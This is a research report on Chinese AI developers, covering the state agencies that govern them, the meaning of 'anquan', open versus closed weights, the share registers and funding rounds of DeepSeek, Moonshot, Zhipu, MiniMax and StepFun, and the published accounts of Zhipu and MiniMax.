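# Priorities and governance of Chinese AI developers

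## The companies, the state bodies and the terms

Chinese AI developers are the companies and research laboratories in mainland China that build general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. About a dozen of them compete with each other and with American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Chinese government reviews generative AI services before the public may use them, plans how AI will spread through the economy, buys some of the developers' products and owns parts of several companies through public funds. Founders, investors, customers and foreign chip controls also put pressure on the developers, sometimes in conflicting directions.

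The present field took shape after two shocks in late 2022. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had made free to download. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released a reasoning model called R1. Its quality and low cost alarmed investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of value of any company in US stock market history.

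In late 2026 Chinese models still trailed the frontier, the highest capability of the time. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests into one score, the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November and the best American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The index had changed its method a few weeks earlier, which set the Chinese models back slightly, so part of the 18-point gap comes from that change. Estimates of the lag ranged from three to nine months.

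### The developers

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei were large technology groups before they built language models. Tech Buzz China (2026) argues in *Forget the Leaderboard* that the clearest division in the field is between laboratories that own their channel to users and those that rent one. A platform company can put a new model into an app that hundreds of millions of people already open every day. A stand-alone company has to find its own audience, win business customers one at a time or sell through another company's cloud.

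Alibaba, an online retailer and China's leading cloud provider, has released Qwen models since April 2023. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, calls its models Hunyuan, or Hy for short. In November 2026 Alibaba brought out Qwen4-Max Preview and Tencent brought out Hy4. Tencent promised to release Hy4 for download, while Alibaba sold access to Qwen4-Max Preview only by monthly subscription, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a comparison by South Korea's OhmyNews.

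Baidu, a search company that Robin Li co-founded in 2000, makes the ERNIE models. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) told investors that the newest, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, ranked second among open-source models on one web development leaderboard, which the company chose itself.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds the Seed models and the Doubao chatbot. It launched Seed 2.1 in June 2026 in its own products and through its cloud service, as 杨 reported in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (2026). ByteDance's great advantage is the size of its audience. Doubao has passed 200 million daily active users, according to the headline of TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). But co-founder Zhang Yiming told staff that he did not expect ByteDance to match the leading American laboratories technically until 2029 or 2030, according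 to local media reports cited in City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*.

Huawei, the telecommunications manufacturer, has its own model family, Pangu, but the other developers need the company mainly for its Ascend processors, the leading domestic substitute for Nvidia's. An analyst told the broadcaster Voice of America that Zhipu and DeepSeek have both been working with Huawei to build systems on Ascend (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

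Five younger companies have no such parent business. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate filings, traces where they came from.

- **DeepSeek** (Hangzhou, 2023) grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its V4.1 Flash model topped the weekly usage ranking of OpenRouter, an online marketplace for access to models, in October 2026, as Global Times' *DeepSeek’s V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings* reports.
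- **Moonshot AI** (Beijing, 2023) makes the Kimi models. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon. Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 3 trillion parameters, was the Chinese model that scored 47 on the index in November.
- **Zhipu**, or Z.ai (Beijing, 2019), came out of Tsinghua's computer science department and makes the GLM models. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It released GLM-5.4 in November, but the larger GLM-5.5 was running late.
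- **MiniMax** (Shanghai, 2021), which Yan Junjie co-founded, makes language and video models and listed in Hong Kong one day after Zhipu. It released M3.1 Flash in October 2026.
- **StepFun** (Shanghai, 2023) makes the Step models. Its chief executive and co-founder, Jiang Daxin, had worked at Microsoft. By August 2026 it was reportedly preparing a Hong Kong listing.

US policy affects some of these companies more than others. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres by companies headquartered in China. Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. In the same report, a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations expected its next flagship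 model, Kimi K4, to slip to about the middle of 2027.

The list of serious competitors also changes quickly. Two start-ups have left it, 01.AI by becoming closely tied to Alibaba and Baichuan by turning to healthcare. Tech Buzz China now counts the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan among the ten active frontier laboratories.

The two main state-backed laboratories are not among those ten. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou Bowen has led since 2024, develops the InternLM models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), formally a non-profit body under state control, became known for its Wu Dao models of 2021. In late 2026, both matter more for their research and evaluation than for the models they supply. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks. In March 2025,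 the US government added BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations.

### The state bodies and the Party above them

No single Chinese agency is in charge of AI. The division of labour below follows Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the officials American negotiators would face in talks on AI safety.

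| Body | What it does in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, algorithms and data, and clears generative AI services for launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy and technical standards |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans investment and computing infrastructure, and has stepped into cases where AI firms restructured overseas |
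| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Funds research and steers innovation policy |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Handles export controls and other trade tools, though the NDRC can take over sensitive cases |
| TC260 | Writes the national technical standards for cybersecurity, including those for generative AI |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Researches the industry and tests products as a think tank under MIIT |

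CAICT has no power to license or punish, but its measurements give officials and buyers a common basis for comparison. According to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*, a 2026 CAICT report compared the services that sell access to models because customers could not easily tell which was faster or better value.

Communist Party commissions rank above the ministries, and the senior leaders who sit on them set the direction that state agencies carry out. This link between Party and state is clearest at the CAC, which regulates chatbots. Its head since 2018, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and in effect Xi Jinping's chief of staff, holds posts on the cyberspace commission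 and on the Central National Security Commission. Ding Xuexiang, another Standing Committee member, is responsible for science and economic planning and works through the Central Science and Technology Commission.

Asia Society thinks Xi deliberately divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders to balance their portfolios. The drawback, it says, is that no body both specialises in the risks of frontier models and has authority across the ministries. Developers therefore answer to agencies with different priorities. For example, the CAC can hold back a product that MIIT and the NDRC would like factories to adopt widely.

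### Anquan, and "development and security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English usually uses different words for protection from accidents and protection from enemies, but Chinese policy uses *anquan* for both, and often for social stability and control of information as well. For example, *anquan* is translated as "security" in the name of the committee TC260, but as "safety" in the title of its best-known AI document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025. The framework covers misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it.

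An official who calls for AI *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", may be concerned about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, a leak of personal data, or a chatbot that gives a politically unacceptable answer about Tiananmen Square. Only the context shows which one is meant. Always translating the word as "safety" makes Chinese policy look closer to the Western field of AI safety than it is, while always using "security" hides the passages where the two overlap.

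Official texts usually pair "security" with "development" (发展和安全). Policy documents tell officials to coordinate the two or give them equal weight, and the generative AI rules of 2023 include the phrase among their general principles. The reasoning is that each aim serves the other, because a country needs development to protect itself and order to grow. The formula includes no rule for when the two conflict, and the emphasis has changed over time. Meinhardt and colleagues point to the crackdown on technology platforms that began in late 2020 as evidence that Beijing keeps adjusting the balance between rapid innovation and tight control of private firms. The order of the words can also change in translation. The network of institutions that represents China in international discussion of AI safety is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name puts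 development first.

### Open and closed weights

A language model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through an app or an API, which lets other software use it.

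Chinese companies and officials generally say "open source", but most of the companies release less than the term implies. In software, it means that a program's source code is public. By the same standard, an open-source model would come with its training data and training code, which few developers anywhere publish. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Party newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, acknowledges that for AI models the phrase mainly refers to open weights.

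Licences vary too. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added the condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. In 2024 Alibaba limited two sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research use.

Publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. Once a company has downloaded them to its own machines, it can retrain the model, and the developer cannot switch that copy off or see what people do with it. Nobody can count all the copies in use either. People's Daily Online put weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter at 119.1 trillion tokens in mid-November 2026 (a token is a short piece of text, the usual unit of billing), but that figure covers only one marketplace and excludes every copy on a private server.

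The label "open" or "closed" fits a particular model better than a company. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's loudest advocates of closed models until the company released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June 2025. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that it would make Qwen3.8-Max the first open model in its top "Max" series, but within three months it reversed course and kept Qwen4-Max Preview closed.

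### Why legal form is a poor guide

Founders, technology platforms and public bodies hold shares in the same companies in different proportions, so WireScreen considers whether a company is private or state-owned the wrong question for all five independents. Moonshot is the best example. None of the thirteen direct shareholders of its Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds among them to their investors and found eighteen government bodies. Tencent has invested in all five companies and competes with them using its own models.

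Owning shares is only one way for the state to direct a company. The CAC's power to clear a service does not depend on state ownership of the company behind it. DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had drawn wide attention. Meinhardt and colleagues cite later reports that some DeepSeek executives faced limits on their travel. None of this would appear in a share register. A public shareholder is not proof of state direction either, since a city fund with a small holding may only want a return on its money. A company's legal form shows who holds certain rights on paper, but who makes its decisions has to be traced separately.

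### The evidence and its common weakness

The written record on Chinese AI developers is larger than outsiders often think. It includes share registers, listing prospectuses, company accounts, laws, technical standards, procurement notices, and the developers' own technical and safety documents. Researchers can also draw on interviews, speeches and surveys, and they can question the models directly, which is easiest when the weights are open.

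Records of decisions are mostly missing. Party commissions do not publish their debates, and a regulator's private instructions to a company seldom become public. Corporate filings are also incomplete, because several of the companies set up a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, that files nothing in China. For these companies, the Chinese register covers only the operating business underneath the holding company.

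Many English-language accounts also come from parties to the rivalry. In late November and early December 2026, People's Daily Online celebrated Moonshot for releasing the largest open model in the world, while VOA, which the US government funds, reported that American chip rules could delay Moonshot's next model. Both stories may well be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a badly skewed picture of the company.

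The companies also have a stake in the dispute. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models in suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and others. Distillation is the training of one model on another's answers. Moonshot had said in July that the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim because the usage logs and training data are private.

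People can also make subtler errors without bad faith. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American debate about China mistakes ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole landscape. For example, a shortage of advanced chips and memory holds Chinese developers back, yet commentators conclude that China will win in AI because it generates about twice as much power as the United States. People can easily make the same mistake with government plans, which are public, detailed and easy to quote. A plan is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but checking whether a developer did it requires looking at the accounts, the contracts and the models themselves.

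## Share registers and prospectuses: who owns and controls the developers

A share in a company normally carries a claim on its profits and a vote on its major decisions. At Chinese AI start-ups, a shareholder's portion of the profits has often differed from their portion of the votes. In April 2026, before Hangzhou-based DeepSeek took any outside money, its founder Liang Wenfeng held 34% of the company in his own name, was entitled to 84.29% of the economic benefit and controlled 100% of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. A partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en owned the other 66%, and he held the rest of his economic interest through it.

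Any of those three numbers could appear in a headline as "Liang's stake", so WireScreen measures direct ownership, economic interest and voting control separately and labels each figure accordingly.

### Two companies in one group

Most of the five independent start-ups began with a holding company abroad and an operating company in China. Venture investors and founders hold shares in the holding company, which normally also sells shares to the public if the group lists on a foreign exchange. The operating company employs the staff, holds the licences and earns the revenue. China's corporate registry publishes the operating company's shareholders, and government bodies hold their shares in that company.

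The Chinese register leaves out much of the venture money. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, for example, range from the mid-teens to 36%. Neither company has confirmed any of them, and WireScreen gives no figure.

Founders' percentages can mislead for the same reason. Yang Zhilin's 51.8% is his holding in Moonshot's Beijing company, and his stake in the whole group may be quite different. In many Chinese internet groups, contracts pass the Chinese operating company's profits to the holding company abroad, so the people on the Chinese register own much less than their percentages suggest.

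A stock market listing closes most of this gap. MiniMax's parent company is listed in Hong Kong, so it publicly discloses the shareholders of the whole group. Zhipu listed as a company incorporated in China, and its prospectus directly gives the holdings of its founders and the state.

### Following shareholders back to their owners

A look-through calculation multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership, then adds the results for chains that end at the same owner. For example, the luggage maker Anhui Korrun told the stock exchange in July 2026 that a subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a fund of 2.9 billion yuan, about 1.38% of the fund. The fund had acquired an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives Korrun 0.0114% of DeepSeek, the figure in its filing, as reported in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*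 (2026).

Voting power can't be calculated by multiplying stakes in this way, because many Chinese investment funds are limited partnerships, in which a managing partner decides how to vote even if it has put in almost none of the money. A public body can therefore have a large look-through interest in a company but no say in it.

Moonshot's ownership can look very different depending on how it is traced. Its direct shareholders include investment funds with 11.8% and 4.0%, and WireScreen found eighteen government bodies behind shareholders like these, with 18.1% between them. The national pension fund, the National Council for Social Security Fund, has the most at 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the central government's state assets commission with 1.3%. Thirteen of the eighteen have 0.6% or less each. The total excludes state enterprises (4.5%) and government guidance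 funds (3.6%), which WireScreen recorded separately, and state money could be counted more broadly or more narrowly than this.

The figure is also hard to call unusual. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. The money passes through national funds, local investment vehicles, state enterprises and privately managed funds. A start-up that raises yuan from Chinese funds will probably receive some state money, whether or not any official has taken an interest in the company. The pension fund accounts for about two-fifths of Moonshot's 18.1%, and a pension fund has an obvious financial reason to invest.

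### Who controlled the five in August 2026

WireScreen traced the figures below on August 6, 2026. They measure different things, so they cannot be ranked against each other.

| Company | Founder's holding or control | State holding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1%, eighteen government bodies |
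| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie's vehicles: 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure given |
| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors; no percentages yet |

Eight Zhipu shareholders have agreed to vote the same way, forming a concert group. Together they hold 30.2%, just above the 30% at which Hong Kong's listing rules treat a holder as a controlling shareholder. Yan controls MiniMax through weighted voting rights, which give some shares more votes than others, although his holding vehicles owned only 22.7% of the stock after the company sold new shares in July. Alibaba was the largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

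StepFun is the least clear case. It became a joint-stock company in April 2026, so the last register WireScreen had was out of date. Shanghai state vehicles, the insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its January funding round.

Alibaba has invested in three of the five, and Tencent in all five. A platform that competes with a start-up may still invest to share in its profits, see its technology early or gain a cloud customer. Counting only the state's shares would miss these shareholders, who know the business far better than a city finance bureau does and have their own products to protect.

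### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek relied on Liang's hedge fund until 2026, when it needed more money for computing power. Its first outside round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang himself reportedly put in 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The second round, in October, reportedly raised 105.5 billion.

DeepSeek has not announced the terms of either round, and as a private company it has no routine duty to do so. The evidence comes from registry filings, disclosures by listed investors and reports from unnamed people. The table shows the direct shareholders of the Hangzhou company after each change in 2026.

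| Direct shareholder | April | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 66% | 60.2% | 49.7% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 34% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round investors' partnership | – | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round investors' partnership | – | – | 17.3% |
| National AI fund | – | 0.28% | 0.39% |

The July figures for the two new shareholders come from 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026), and the November column from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). The other two July figures are calculated from the registered capital. Most press accounts of the November change relied on Qichacha, a commercial service that collects registry data. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports the same increase in capital directly from the official company registry.

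WireScreen's figure of 81.6% for Liang's stake is out of date. Registry filings show a stake of 67.4% after the second round, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). His share of the votes could be much higher. Outside investors put their money into the two partnerships, Chengli and Chengyan, and the same small company manages both. Liang owns 99% of that company, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (2026). His own shares and those held by the two partnerships and Ningbo Cheng'en make up 99.6% of the register. If he still controls Ningbo Cheng'en, as he did in April, he controls all of those votes.

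DeepSeek's first-round investors accepted a five-year ban on selling their stakes and did not expect board seats, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣*. In return, they received priority access to financial information and to later rounds.

**The national AI fund.** The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is state-backed and has about 60 billion yuan, is the only reported exception to these terms. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the fund invested in DeepSeek directly, kept its voting rights, and was exempt from the five-year ban. The register supports part of this account, since the fund appears there under its own name and Tencent and CATL do not.

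The fund reportedly paid 1 billion yuan. Korrun's filing implied a value of about 350 billion yuan for the whole company, and 0.28% of that is about 980 million, close to the reported price. The fund bought again in November. If it paid the same price as the other investors, the second purchase also cost about 980 million yuan, calculated from the registered capital and the reported size of the round. The two purchases together would be roughly 3% of the fund's money.

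The fund's 0.39% vote cannot carry or block a resolution. The fund could have much more influence if a private agreement gave it a veto or a right to inspect DeepSeek's plans, but no such agreement is public. The exception does show that Liang was willing to give a state fund terms that he refused to Tencent.

State-linked investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, in October, compared with 2% of the first. The Information obtained details of the deal and reported the figure in *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, and 聯合新聞網 repeated the breakdown in *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities, both new investors, put in 8 billion yuan each.

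Nobody has published the shareholding that this money bought, but it can be estimated. The following is arithmetic:

- 27% of 105.5 billion yuan is about 28.5 billion.
- Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value after the round at 615.5 billion yuan, which makes the new state-linked holding about 4.6%.
- 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* gives a slightly lower value, 607.8 billion, which makes it 4.7%.
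- Adding the national AI fund's first purchase, diluted by the new shares, brings the total to about 4.9%.

The registry allows a rough check of the leaked 27%. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists each investor's share of the second partnership. The entries linked to China Mobile, CITIC Securities, China Telecom, China Life and the investment bank CICC add up to 24.9% of the partnership, or 4.3% of DeepSeek. Adding the national AI fund's 0.39% brings the total to 4.7%, so the leaked figure looks about right.

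This estimate is not comparable with Moonshot's 18.1%, because WireScreen counted only government bodies in that total. Most of DeepSeek's new state money comes from state enterprises and financial firms, some of which also have private shareholders. The estimate also leaves out any state money inside the private funds. For example, several state banks hold small indirect stakes from the first round through a national green development fund.

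The new money does not appear to have weakened Liang's position. Most outside investors in the second round, apart from the national fund, have no vote, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind the funds. 杨 reports that it turned down one investor whom several fund managers wanted to bring in, and that it left almost no room to negotiate better terms. At least one state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

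### The state as investor, regulator and procurer

The broadest study of the state's role in Chinese AI companies, Cheng and Lim's *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025), predates these deals. It examined fifteen companies that the science ministry had named as AI national champions, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei but none of the five start-ups. Cheng and Lim argue that the state works with private AI companies more through minority shareholdings, incentives and contracts than through direct command.

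In the study, state ownership averaged 6.17% across fifteen companies, but ten had no state equity and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision had 41.6%. Without Hikvision, the average falls to 3.6% (calculated from the study's figures). The study reports state shareholdings in only three companies in its text but five in its table. The data come from December 2024 and cover the parent company or main operating entity, so the average would miss a state holding in a subsidiary.

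The study is more useful on how a minority shareholder can gain influence. A subsidiary of China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of the speech recognition company iFlytek. The subsidiary received a board seat, and it nominates a member of a strategy committee that iFlytek set up. The insurer Ping An has a similar committee, which includes the chairman of a Shenzhen state investment company. Ping An reported that it had adopted all of the members' suggestions. Cheng and Lim take this as a sign that the committee has real influence, but Ping An could report the same of a committee that never disagreed with management.

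As a regulator, the state often acts through local governments that want AI companies in their area. Shenzhen set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for AI research and model training. In 2022 Wuhan licensed Baidu's driverless taxis for commercial service before any national law settled who was liable for an accident, and by 2024 Baidu had more than 400 of them there. Company leaders also try to influence policy. Baidu's Robin Li used his seat on a national political advisory body to propose rules that favoured self-driving cars, and Tencent's founder Pony Ma submitted more than 50 proposals as a member of the national legislature.

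The Chinese state buys AI systems but restricts what suppliers may do with government data. Cheng and Lim argue that companies therefore often train on public, synthetic or proprietary data instead. Their argument goes against a common view that access to surveillance data gives Chinese developers a large advantage.

Overall, Cheng and Lim conclude that companies follow state priorities because they know what officials expect, without needing to be told. That is plausible, but it can hardly be tested with documents of this kind, because a company that anticipates an official's wishes would leave the same records as one that simply sees a good market. Cheng and Lim themselves say that public information does not capture every channel of state influence.

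### Controls outside the share register

The evidence for state powers that don't come from shareholding is uneven, and there is very little evidence for some of these powers at the five start-ups.

The clearest case is the pressure on developers to give up holding companies abroad. StepFun dismantled its two-layer structure in April 2026, and WireScreen links the change to regulatory pressure on such structures. Moonshot is reportedly considering the same step before a Hong Kong listing. Moving the whole group into a Chinese company puts all its shareholders under Chinese law, which matters if the founders want to sell the business to a foreign buyer.

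Beijing can also intervene in such a sale. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The ministry could do this without owning shares in Manus and despite the company's move to Singapore.

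Share registers generally miss these controls, but they partly show special management shares, or "golden shares". The register lists the holding, usually about 1%, but may not list the special rights attached to it, such as a veto over investments or senior appointments. The Communist Party proposed these shares in 2013 for state media companies, and a fund under the CAC has since bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, according to Cheng and Lim. The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is similarly small, but the published accounts mention only an ordinary vote.

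Party committees are harder to assess. Chinese company law provides for Party organisations in companies, including private ones, and requires companies to support their activities. We cannot tell from the law whether such a committee discusses model releases or mainly organises study sessions. WireScreen did not trace Party committees at the five start-ups, and Cheng and Lim's sample leaves those companies out, so neither study documents a business decision involving a Party committee at any of the five.

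Meinhardt and colleagues cite reported travel limits on some DeepSeek executives. These would be a more direct form of control, since they apply to the people who know how the models work. The evidence for the limits comes from press reports, and no order has been published.

There is no comparable case of informal guidance on listings. DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, targeted for 2027. The accounts by 刘 and ARY News describe only the company's own preparations, so an official may or may not have encouraged it to choose Shanghai over Hong Kong or New York.

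### Whether state money brings state direction

State investors can direct a developer only if they have some means of getting their way, and their shares in DeepSeek do not provide one. The state-linked investors who entered in October hold about 5% of the economic interest, nearly all of it through a partnership that Liang's company manages. Yang holds a majority of Moonshot's Chinese company, and Yan has most of the votes at MiniMax. The case for founder control is weakest at Zhipu, but its concert group still holds more than three times as much as the state and Tsinghua combined.

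The order of events also counts against the claim. None of the five began as a state-owned company, and state capital came in later. DeepSeek had released its best-known models, with open weights, more than a year before the national AI fund first bought shares in the company. In May 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026) relayed reports that a state semiconductor fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's first round, but state-linked investors ended up supplying only 2% of it.

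A better argument for state influence is that the investors can offer more than cash. Cheng's article in the state-owned China Daily describes new state investors at Moonshot, including China Mobile, a Beijing AI fund and a fund under a Shanghai state group. A researcher quoted there expects such investors to bring computing power and data. China Mobile could also put Moonshot's agent into telephone services with hundreds of millions of users. A start-up short of chips would be reluctant to annoy such a shareholder, even one without a vote. But this leverage comes from China Mobile's network and data centres, so the company would have it as a supplier even if it owned no shares.

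Cheng and Lim suggest that visible state ownership attracts sanctions and suspicion abroad, which would give founders a reason to care where their capital comes from. It would also explain why the state often keeps its holdings small. However, their evidence is American action against Chinese companies in general, and they do not describe a developer that refused state equity for this reason. Low state ownership has not reliably protected companies. The US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, although Cheng and Lim had found no state equity in either.

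DeepSeek's terms are the closest thing to documented resistance, and they applied equally to private and state investors. Liang reportedly wanted shareholders who would wait years for a return while the company did basic research and kept releasing open models. He could insist on this because DeepSeek had more willing investors than it had room for. A developer running out of money would have had to accept more conditions from its investors, whether state or private.

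## Accounts and market data: how the developers earn, spend and compete

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million, or about 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue. In the first half of 2026, revenue was five times higher, at 954 million yuan, and the loss had shrunk to 2.07 billion, or more than 2 yuan for every yuan of revenue, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

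Zhipu and MiniMax have had to publish regular accounts since they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. These accounts give the clearest view of how a Chinese AI start-up earns and spends money.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The smaller loss is partly an accounting effect. Before a listing, investors often hold shares that the company may have to buy back. Accountants treat those shares as a debt that grows as the company becomes more valuable, and this growth adds to the reported loss. It added 429 million yuan to Zhipu's loss in the first half of 2025 and $254 million to MiniMax's. This item almost disappeared after the listings, when the shares became ordinary ones. Both companies also publish an adjusted loss, which leaves out this item, staff share awards and listing costs. Both had a larger adjusted loss in 2026 than in 2025, as the table shows. The MiniMax figures come from its *Interim Results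 Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| First half of the year | Zhipu, 2025 | Zhipu, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191m yuan | 954m yuan | $30m | $117m |
| Loss | 2,358m yuan | 2,072m yuan | $402m | $358m |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752m yuan | 1,964m yuan | $139m | $293m |
| Research and development | 1,595m yuan | 2,131m yuan | $124m | $297m |
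| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |

Each company spent more than twice its revenue on research and development in 2026. MiniMax attributes the increase in its spending mainly to the cloud computing it rented for training. At the end of June, Zhipu owed its computing suppliers 1.43 billion yuan, about one and a half times its revenue for the half-year.

Zhipu's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell by almost half because the company changed what it sells. In early 2025, 85% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines, at a margin of 59%. A year later, 86.5% came from its cloud platform, at a margin of 25%. That 25% was an improvement for the cloud business, which had made no gross profit in early 2025.

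The change also affects who has influence over the company. Zhipu describes installation as a service for large enterprises and public institutions, which want data security and support for domestic chips. It now earns most of its money from people and businesses that use its models through the cloud, mainly to write code. Its accounts divide revenue by type of service, not by country or kind of customer, so they don't show how much comes from abroad or from state bodies.

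MiniMax reports where its customers are. It earned $70.8 million outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, or 60.8% of its revenue, down from 71.8% a year earlier. Revenue from outside the mainland more than tripled in that time, but mainland revenue grew more than fivefold from a small base.

MiniMax used to be mainly a consumer company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, reports in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* that apps such as Talkie, an AI companion, brought in around 70% of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025. In the first half of 2026, developers and businesses brought in 63% of revenue. The shift has not yet brought MiniMax's margin back to its 2025 level, since the 17.9% it reported was higher than a year earlier but well below the 25.4% that Digital Today gives for the whole of 2025.

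Investors are paying for most of the research at Zhipu and MiniMax. In July 2026 Zhipu sold new shares for about 27.2 billion yuan, enough to cover six and a half years of losses at the latest half-year rate. MiniMax raised about $2 billion the same month, bringing its cash above $3 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026).

Such investors can change their minds quickly. Zhipu's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July, and its market value at times exceeded HK$1 trillion, although it had earned only $106 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The shares then fell 40% in two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Falling behind on one model can make it much harder for a listed developer to fund the next.

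### Revenue and spending beside American developers

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The estimate comes from an October 2026 report, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, which Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises. It covers consumer apps, access to models, enterprise and government projects, licensing fees and indirect revenue. Indirect revenue is inevitably uncertain because estimating it requires judging how much of a company's other business exists thanks to AI.

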